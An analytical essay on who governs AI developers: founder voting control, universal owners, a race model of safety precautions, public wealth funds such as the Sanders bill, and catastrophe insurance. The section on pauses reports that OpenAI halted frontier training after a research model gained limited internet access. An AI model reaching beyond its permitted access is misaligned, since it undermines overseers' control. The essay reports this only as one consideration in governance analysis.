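Suppose that seven founders have 50.1% of the votes in an AI company and the rest of humanity holds the other 49.9% in the same pattern as it holds shares in general. Seven people are a negligible part of the world's population, so the Lorenz curve for everybody else keeps its shape but shrinks to 49.9% of its former height. If *v* is the founders' fraction of the votes and *G* is the Gini coefficient for ordinary shares, the new coefficient is *1 − (1 − v)(1 − G)*. This gives 0.95 if *G* is 0.90 (1 − 0.499 × 0.10) and 0.96 if *G* is 0.92.

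If the founders have 61% of the votes, as at Anthropic, the coefficient is between 0.96 and 0.97, and OGI's advantage over nationalisation nearly disappears.

The illustration favors OGI by counting the minority's votes as influence. When one group has a fixed majority and votes together, the remaining 49.9% cannot change a result. If the coefficient measured the power to decide votes instead, it would be almost 1.

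In other respects the illustration is unfair. It leaves out governments' power to regulate the company and the trust, whose members elect most of Anthropic's board without holding any of the general votes. It also still relies on the doubtful assumption that all Americans would have equal influence over a national project. But American voters can at least remove a president, whereas Class A holders cannot remove the founders.

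### Why a pension fund might care about strangers

If ordinary shareholders did have the votes, the largest might vote cautiously. Pension funds and index funds own small parts of almost every listed company, so when one company harms the others, the funds lose money. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called these investors "universal owners" in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). Universal owners have a financial reason to care about externalities, at least those that reduce the value of their other investments.

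The earlier hypothetical release, in which a developer worth $1 trillion gains $20 billion at a 1% risk of catastrophe, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every company, including the developer.

- Its share of the gain is $200 million.
- Its expected loss on the developer's shares is 1% of 1% of $1 trillion, or $100 million.
- If the catastrophe cost the other companies $10 trillion, its expected loss on their shares is $1 billion.

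The fund should oppose the release, as it would whenever it expected a catastrophe to do more than $1 trillion of damage to the other companies. A founder who owned 3% of the developer and nothing else would expect to gain $600 million and lose $300 million, and so would go ahead on financial grounds.

Universal owners have occasionally changed a company's direction. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the board because large fund managers supported its campaign over climate change. ExxonMobil has one vote per share, but at Anthropic the holder of the Class F share would outvote the same coalition.

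New York City's pension funds have had little influence over Anthropic. In October 2026 Mark Levine, the official who oversees the funds, sent Anthropic a letter asking it to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. The funds had about $330 billion in assets but only $7 million in Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that Levine's office said the holding would grow automatically once Anthropic joined the Russell 3000, a stock index that the city tracks. Anthropic published its prospectus 11 days after the letter became public and listed the following month.

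An index investor cannot easily threaten to sell, because its rules require it to hold whatever is in the index. The analytics firm Intropic expected such funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, The Korea Times reports. These funds pay the market price even if they think the company's precautions are inadequate. A universal owner that has no votes and cannot credibly threaten to sell can do little except write to the company.

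A universal owner's interests also differ from the public's. AI harms a fund only by lowering the value of its assets, so a disaster among people too poor to buy much from listed companies would barely affect it. If AI promised to raise profits across the whole economy, a universal owner might press developers to move faster unless it believed the danger was large, since it would gain from every company that used their products.

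A further objection is that common ownership may weaken competition. An investor with equal stakes in five AI developers gains nothing when one takes customers from another by cutting its prices, and would prefer them all to charge more. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that overlapping ownership of American airlines raised fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. They found that the correlation between common ownership and fares came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and that ownership itself did not raise fares.

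Even if Azar and his colleagues are right, the objection is weaker for AI safety than for air fares, because price competition benefits customers, while competition to release a dangerous system first puts everybody at risk. But investors who can discourage competition to release first can also discourage price competition, and would profit from doing so.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of dangerous competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Their model predates OGI, but it helps explain why the number of companies and the pattern of ownership both matter.

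There are *n* teams trying to build a transformative AI. Each has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, μ, measures how much skill counts in the race compared with cutting corners.

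Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A little more precaution makes a team's victory safer, but this benefits the team only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/*n* when all choose alike. The precaution also reduces its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and each victory it gives up costs it *es*, the difference between its own safe victory and a rival's. These effects balance when *1/n = es/μ*, so each team chooses

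*s = μ/(ne)*,

or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more enmity both reduce precautions. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Enmity (*e*) | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

These percentages depend on the choice of μ and are not forecasts of real danger. They show why OGI-1 is attractive, although an American OGI-1 company would still face a Chinese project, so there would be two teams. OGI-N with five companies has a much higher risk at the same level of enmity.

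Cross-ownership reduces enmity. In the earlier example, American and Chinese investors each own 20% of the other country's company, so a country receives $800 billion if its own company wins and $200 billion if the rival's does. The rival's victory is worth a quarter as much, so *e* falls from 1 to 0.75, and the risk with two teams falls from 50% to 33%. If each side owned a third of the other's company, *e* would be 0.5 and the race would no longer cause any risk in the model.

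In the extreme case, this removes the difference between OGI-1 and OGI-N. If the same investors owned equal stakes in all five companies and made the decisions in each, they would not care which one won, and none of the five would have a reason to cut corners. Universal ownership would then have the same effect as a merger, which is why it worries competition lawyers.

This depends on these investors making the decisions. Some ownership already overlaps, since Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Google's Class N shares have no votes, and the enmity that affects Anthropic's choices comes mainly from its seven founders. Their stakes in the company were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which weakens the financial motive to win. Enmity can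 also have non-financial causes. Founders who believe that a careless rival would ruin the world may regard its victory as a disaster, and in the model that belief makes them take fewer precautions themselves.

A leader with a clear advantage can be safer. Suppose everybody knows that one team's capability exceeds the next team's by Δ. If the leader chooses precautions *s*, the second team can overtake it only by taking precautions below *s − Δ*. It would then win an AI that is safe with a probability of at most *s − Δ*, whereas staying behind is worth *(1 − e)s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *Δ/e*. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose precautions of 0.3 if *e* is 1, or 0.6 if *e* is 0.5. The subsidies and restrictions on rivals in OGI-1 would increase Δ, and shared ownership would reduce *e*, so the two parts of Bostrom's proposal could reinforce each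 other.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability. The strongest possible team takes the same precautions as before, and every weaker team takes fewer to make up for its weakness. This complicates shareholder supervision of AI companies, because investors need disclosure to judge the danger, but rivals read the same documents and learn where they stand.

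The model is heavily simplified. It has one race with one winner, while real companies release a succession of products, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Anthropic says in its prospectus that advanced capability and safety reinforce each other. If so, a company need not choose between winning and being careful, but Anthropic's own conduct gives some reason to doubt that the two always go together.

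### Promises and pauses

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and lowered it again to 1.7 a year later.

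The timing does not prove that investors asked for the change. Anthropic was still private, and it already had a trust to protect its mission from investors. Its later statements to investors fit the race model better. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company in that position has reason to abandon a promise to pause on its own, even if no shareholder asks it to.

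Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and it has declined to build image and video generators that could have made money. The second decision is weaker evidence because it also saved computing power for the company's main products. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate to the problem.

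In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models through trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had no stock-market investors who could have prompted or opposed these pauses. The pauses show that a leading developer can pause some of its work for a couple of weeks in a close race, but a year-long pause would be much harder. Anthropic, for example, has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments and would have to keep paying many of its suppliers while its newest work was paused.

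### Shareholder proposals and share prices

Investors who want more caution can put a proposal to a company's annual meeting. Proposals on AI have won substantial support at companies with one vote per share. In 2024, proposals for reports on the company's use of AI and the ethical guidelines it followed won about 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Neither passed, and both concerned disclosure about fairly ordinary uses of AI, so the results are weak evidence of whether investors would vote to delay a profitable model.

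Where founders control the votes, a proposal they oppose would fail even with overwhelming support from other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, so a proposal he opposes cannot get more than about 40%. At Anthropic, the founders have 61%, so the limit is 39%. KSL reports that their Class F share applies to shareholder proposals in general.

Meta's experience suggests that resisting shareholders' safety concerns can be expensive for a company's owners. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject. Those shareholders had identified a real danger that was also a financial risk. But courts could trace the harms to Meta, and Meta could afford to pay for them. Shareholders have less reason to guard against a catastrophe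 so large that limited liability would spare them most of the cost.

A falling share price might discipline a company even when votes cannot, because it makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Investors were evidently paying attention, but they had reason to fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft. A company that responds to that fear may release its next product sooner.

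Anthropic's listing is a more direct example. Its prospectus included warnings about catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and investors still sought several times more shares than were available. These risks may have lowered the price, but nobody can observe what it would have been without them. The worst outcomes may not lower the price at all. Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility, because no portfolio would pay out afterwards. Share prices can therefore help gauge the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, but they are nearly useless for gauging the risk of extinction.

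### Protection from investors, or from everybody?

The usual defence of founder control is that investors would otherwise force a careful company to chase profits. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 gives this defence some support. OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable stakes in the company pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

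Formal control over the board was not enough to resist people who could withdraw money or labour. Anthropic's founders have more protection against investors, but they too need staff and computing power. Their employees also have a formal role, through Class E votes that could help the founders overrule the trust. This is less alarming because, according to Mowshowitz, the votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity.

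The Class F share is harder to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic left it out of the first confidential draft of its prospectus and added it in a later version, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement. The trust could already elect most of the board. The new share gave the founders control over the remaining directors and over shareholder proposals, which makes a hostile takeover harder. It also prevents investors from using those proposals to demand more caution.

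Whether the Class F share makes Anthropic safer depends on who wants to take the risk. It protects the public if investors want a reckless release and the founders refuse. But it also protects the founders if they want the release and investors are afraid of it, in which case the outcome depends on the trust and its four directors. Anthropic's public statements make the first case easy to imagine. The second becomes more plausible as the AI race tightens, particularly if universal owners come to hold a large part of the company and the founders are convinced that only they can be trusted to win.

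A narrower kind of protection could let the founders' extra votes count only against proposals to weaken precautions. Ordinary shareholders could then pass proposals to strengthen precautions even if the founders objected. Somebody would have to decide which proposals did which, and the founders would surely argue that slowing Anthropic down helps a more dangerous rival. The trust could decide, provided that the founders and employees could not overrule it.

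## Would public funds that own AI shares change who governs?

A public wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets on behalf of citizens. If it owned shares in AI developers, citizens could receive part of the profits and the state could vote on company decisions. Either is possible without the other, since a fund could hold non-voting shares and pay everyone a dividend, or a government could hold a veto over a company without earning anything from it. Only the votes could change who runs a developer, though the income might change how strictly the government regulates that developer.

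### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would provide both. AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, leaving the US Treasury with half of every class of each company's stock. They would have to issue new shares to pay it, regardless of their own rules. As the American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the Treasury. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

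The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, so Alphabet and Microsoft would presumably have to split up.

Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on each company's board. Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders, but the fund's representatives could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without being liable for it.

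Because the tax covers every class of share, founders could not keep control through special stock. Anthropic would presumably have to issue the Treasury a second Class F share, equal to the one that gives its founders their majority. The Treasury would also get half of the Class T stock, which elects most of the board.

A fund with half the votes can block a resolution but cannot pass one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised that the government could use its votes and equal representation on each board to block harmful decisions. But managers do not usually need a resolution to release a model. If they wanted to release a dangerous one and the board split evenly, the board could not order them to stop, and the release would go ahead. An even split would prevent the release only if the company already required board approval for releases, and the fund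 would need at least one other director's support to introduce that requirement.

Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, about $1,020 per person. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable.

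The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no further action by mid-August. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders has said he will revive a different AI bill in January. That bill would ban superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. Sanders evidently does not rely on share ownership alone to stop the most dangerous projects.

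### OpenAI's offer and Trump's stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and might pay returns directly to them. OpenAI did not specify the fund's size or who would control it. In July the company reportedly offered to donate 5% of its shares to the government and hoped that other developers would match it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) lists voting rights among the unsettled questions. Even with full voting rights, a 5% holder could not overrule the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors.

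The sums are also much smaller than those in the Sanders bill. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's donation would provide about $6 per American. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in the other large AI-related companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would bring the fund to around $800 billion, enough to pay each American about $117 a year.

Trump has rejected nationalising the leading AI companies but is open to owning part of them, TGCOM24 reports in *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. His remarks left open whether the government would get voting rights, and the terms of its existing investments vary too much to show whether it would.

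| Proposal or deal | State's holding | Votes or vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of every class of share | Half the votes, plus board seats |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Undecided |
| Trump's possible stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | Votes, which the government must usually cast with Intel's board |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | A "golden share" | Veto over some company decisions |

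The Intel deal gave the government no board seat and no special right to information, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government also promised to vote with the board, which strengthens Intel's management against its other shareholders. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, a gain of more than $30 billion on the government's $8.9 billion.

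The government can also influence AI companies without owning them. Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model days before news of the 5% offer, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The White House was instrumental in reinstating Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, although the government had no stake in the company, CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Board seats would add to these powers if they let the state's representatives learn of a danger while a model was still in training, but a stake on Intel's terms would not.

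### What the oil funds control

Alaska and Norway have put oil revenue into public funds. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, Alaska created its fund by constitutional amendment in 1976. Alaska pays residents an annual dividend, while Norway spends its fund's returns on public services.

Alaska's Permanent Fund paid each eligible resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The payment gives residents no vote on where companies drill, and the state's power over drilling comes from its laws and leases. An AI fund that worked the same way would distribute some of the gains from AI but leave the developers' managers in control.

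Norway's fund owns shares in oil companies. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that this has not made the companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. The first point is a fair warning against expecting public shareholding to change a company by itself. Norway's dependence is harder to blame on the shares, because oil revenue fills the fund and the country would depend on oil even if the fund sold all its oil shares. The fund also usually owns only a small percentage of each of the thousands of companies it invests in, so it is a poor guide to what a 50% owner could do.

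### When the regulator is also an owner

Nathan Sanders and Schneier mainly object that a government with AI shares would want those shares to rise. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Officials might relax safety rules for the same reason.

Owning AI shares would give the government a real conflict of interest, but taxing profits already does. Suppose a safety rule delays a model and costs its developer $20 billion in profit. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so the government would lose $4.2 billion even if it owned no shares. If it owned a fraction *s* of the company, it would lose *0.21 + 0.79s* of the profit in total, which is about $5 billion with a 5% stake and $12.1 billion with a 50% stake. The 5% stake OpenAI offered would add little to the conflict,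 but the 50% stake in the Sanders bill would nearly triple the government's loss.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would rather tax data centres' energy use or AI output, but revenue from those taxes would also grow with the industry, so governments would still have a financial reason not to restrict it. Shares create a sharper conflict in one respect, because their price can fall on the day officials announce a restriction, and everybody can see how much the fund lost.

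To limit conflicts of interest, the bill would bar commissioners from owning AI shares and from working for an AI company for five years after leaving. But Congress and the president would still make the safety rules, and they would have to explain to voters why those rules had shrunk the annual payment. A government that believed a release had a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of harm should still give up $12.1 billion to prevent the release. The money would matter more when experts disagreed about the danger, as they usually do with AI.

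Ownership could also distort how the government treats competitors. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. This objection is strong against individual deals, such as a stake in OpenAI alone, but weaker against the Sanders bill, which would give the government the same fraction of every large AI company.

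### Politics in the boardroom

The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, expects government-appointed directors to pursue political agendas and companies to compete for the White House's favour. An administration might, for instance, use its board seats to press for changes to a chatbot's political answers that it had no legal power to demand.

The bill contains some protection against this. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But the president would have to choose all nominees from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House, so a party that controlled both chambers could at least choose which of its opponents to list.

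Supporters can reply that AI companies already make political choices without any say from voters. The alternative to directors who are too close to politicians is founders whom nobody elected. The LPE Project, which publishes left-wing work on law and political economy, sees a public voice in the decisions of the country's largest companies as one of the bill's chief attractions.

A fund that owned half of every developer would also own competing companies. This worries the American Action Forum, but it could make AI safer if the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is right. The bill gives up much of this advantage by forbidding the commission from voting in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. The clause is meant to protect customers from price-fixing, but read literally, it could also stop the commission from asking five developers to pause together.

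### Would investors still pay for AI?

The bill's effect on investment would go beyond the initial loss to shareholders, because the Treasury would also receive half of all shares a company issued later. Suppose a company sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. It would have to give the Treasury an equal number free. Private investors would provide all the money but receive only half the return, so the data centre would have to be worth at least $20 billion for them to break even. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or using past profits, since the fund would then bear half the cost. Young companies with small profits and no easy access to loans would suffer most.

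Critics also told The Center Square that companies would move abroad. The bill would treat a company that left as American if its old shareholders still owned most of it, or if its managers and significant business stayed in the United States. These rules would not cover a new competitor founded by foreigners in another country. How much these objections count against the bill depends on one's view of the AI race. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may welcome less investment in American companies, but not if the same money funds a less careful project elsewhere.

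### Humanity's data, Americans' dividends

The bill justifies public ownership on the grounds that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and must benefit humanity. But the payments would go only to Americans. If the fund shared its $350 billion with the whole world, each person would get about $43.

Foreign investors would also pay part of the tax. A Japanese pension fund with 1% of Anthropic would end up with 0.5%, and its members would receive nothing from the American fund. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model is meant to prevent this kind of expropriation. Most people outside the United States own no AI shares, though, so the bill would leave them no worse off. Their governments could set up funds and buy shares at the market price, as Norway's fund does, but poor countries have little money to invest and no large AI companies to tax.

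### Cash, shares or an off switch

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing the gains if AI takes over most paid work. They rank the proposals chiefly by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the companies and machines that produce the income.

| Arrangement | What citizens receive | How they can influence companies |
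|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | By voting for the politicians who tax and regulate |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income or services from a state fund | Also through the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | By using their own votes, if the shares have any |
| Basic capital with off switches | Their own equipment, with a device to control it | By shutting the equipment down |

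The order is approximate. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholdings. Share class also matters, as founder control at Anthropic shows.

A government could instead give people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted control. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons it might not: people may save too little, the state may be able to manage investments more cheaply, and concentrated ownership may harm everyone else. The last reason is the most relevant to governance. Somebody who sells her shares to pay a debt receives the full price, but the sale may also help a few rich owners gain power over her neighbours. This externality is an argument for limiting sales or keeping the shares in a common fund.

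### Would a legal share still count?

All of these arrangements except the off switch depend on companies obeying the law. Trammell and Ho describe the fear that companies might stop obeying it once they no longer needed people. On this account, democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed workers, who could organise and strike. If machines did the work, strikes would no longer threaten employers.

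Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. This is good evidence that people can keep an income without bargaining power at work, but weaker evidence about a world in which almost nobody has that power, because today's pensioners have adult children with jobs, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to collect one.

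A company's need for staff can also limit its board, as it did when OpenAI's employees helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. If AI had been doing most of the work, the employees could not have put the same pressure on the directors. A public fund's directors would then have less to fear from a staff revolt, but they would depend on whoever controlled the AI systems to carry out their orders. If that person refused, the fund would need courts and police that the company could not disable or replace.

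The state, too, might break its promise. A fund gives shareholder votes to officials, whom citizens can direct only while elections work. A government that received hundreds of billions of dollars from AI companies would need less tax from its citizens and might therefore become less responsive to them. Individual shareholdings would avoid some of this danger, but the same government would run the courts that protected them.

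Off switches would give citizens a power that did not depend on a court. Trammell and Ho liken their use to a strike, but warn of immense risks if people could destroy critical infrastructure. The switches would also be hard to design, because millions of people would have to act together if each switch controlled a tiny part of a data centre, but if a few switches could stop all of it, their holders could blackmail everybody else. The company might also build new data centres without switches. Owners would therefore have to insist on switches while companies still needed their money and consent, and under the Sanders bill the public's directors would need at least one other vote to do so.

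## Can liability and insurance restrain catastrophic risk?

Liability and insurance could make an AI developer more careful without changing who owns it. Courts make the developer pay for the harm it causes, and an insurer that agrees to cover those payments has a reason to prevent the harm. If the law also requires developers to carry insurance, a developer cannot operate until an insurer accepts its precautions.

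Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 billion or more in the coming year, and it buys $50 billion of insurance for that year. The insurer's expected payout is $500 million, so it has to charge a higher premium than that. If new safeguards halve the chance of a catastrophe, the expected payout falls to $250 million. An insurer that can verify the safeguards can pass on the saving, which gives the developer a reason to install them if they cost less than $250 million a year. Without insurance, the developer's managers would weigh that cost against a disaster that will probably never happen while they are in charge.

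Insurance can also make the developer less careful, because somebody else will pay for part of any accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance improves safety only where insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can make the customer pay the first part of any claim. They can inspect, as American nuclear insurers do when they send engineers to power stations. They can set conditions, as cyber insurers do when they refuse to cover a company whose staff log in with only a password. They can also exclude a danger from the policy or turn the customer away. Some fund research and lobby for regulation. American car insurers, for example, pay for an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they campaigned to make airbags compulsory.

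Insurers' efforts to reduce risk sometimes work. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. But an insurer also saves money when its customers become harder to sue, even if they do just as much harm. Employment insurers have concentrated on coaching companies to avoid lawsuits, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach.

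### Where insurance should work best

Trout expects insurance to help most with accidents that are rare, enormous and harmful to outsiders, who, unlike customers, cannot put pressure on a company by abandoning its product. Developers may neglect the risk of these accidents even if they could afford to pay for the damage, because safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all, and start-up founders tend to be overconfident. A single insurer that covered every leading developer would not care which of them won the race, so it would have no "enmity", the term in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model for how much a team minds a rival winning.

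Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without a new law. He would require the few most advanced developers each to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and chemical, biological or nuclear harm. The insurer would need a strong credit rating. It could not be a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent), because it would overlook the same risks as its parent.

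Frontier AI easily meets one of Trout's conditions, that the insurer has a few large customers. Insurance staff told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, since one claim can ruin the insurer's results for the year.

The type of insurer matters too. Nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting as good private regulators involve mutuals, which belong to their customers. A mutual's members benefit directly from the research it funds and have reason to watch one another. If AI developers failed to form one, Trout would have the government compel ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly. The drawback of a mutual is that developers would set their own terms, and an insurer run by overconfident developers might well be overconfident itself. The credit rating would offer some protection, although the rating agency would know less about AI than the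 developers.

Insurance also works better under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered all the companies could therefore save money by keeping the industry's normal precautions low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report whose contributors included insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes strict liability for certain catastrophic harms so that insurers would focus more on the technology and less on legal defences.

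AI is furthest from meeting the condition that insurers can see what their customers do. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this lack of visibility as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Developers' caution can make it worse. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos, for instance, left underwriters unable to judge the model's hacking abilities for themselves. Trout replies that insurers could at least base premiums on things they can easily check, such as the scale of a company's operations. Such premiums would discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but would not reward it for being safer than a rival of the same size.

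Insurers also have to think of a danger before they can price it. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and that day's attacks cost the industry $32.5 billion. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Researchers have already described many possible AI catastrophes, which puts insurers in a better position than before 2001, but a new kind of system could still fail in a way nobody has described.

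Deliberate misuse is harder for insurers to deal with than accidents. Somebody who uses a model to build a weapon does not care about the developer's premium. The insurer could require the developer to add safeguards against misuse, but would have to keep up with attempts to get around them.

### Nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, concentrated liability on the plant's operator and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers responded by pooling their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers. Congress has repeatedly renewed the act, most recently until 2065.

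Nuclear insurers judged the danger of reactor accidents well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

Accurate pricing did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant was insured, and since 1975 every operator in the country had also been required to pay a share of the losses if an accident at another operator's plant exceeded its insurance. This gave operators a reason to monitor one another, but they owed the money only after an accident and did little beforehand. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades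 their managers. They also founded a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members and uses its inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this arrangement an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation.

Insurance was only partly responsible for this success, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could take away an operator's licence. When peer pressure failed with one operator, the institute leaked damaging information to the commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The reforms also came only after a frightening accident that did limited harm. AI developers might not get such a warning before a much worse accident.

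CSIS adds that there were only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a single AI model may run inside thousands of unrelated businesses. This is a serious problem for insuring those businesses, because one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. It is less of a problem for Trout's proposal, which would insure only a handful of developers.

### Cyber insurance: good profits, little discipline

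In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. By industry standards they had priced the risk well, and they have continued to do so except during the pandemic years.

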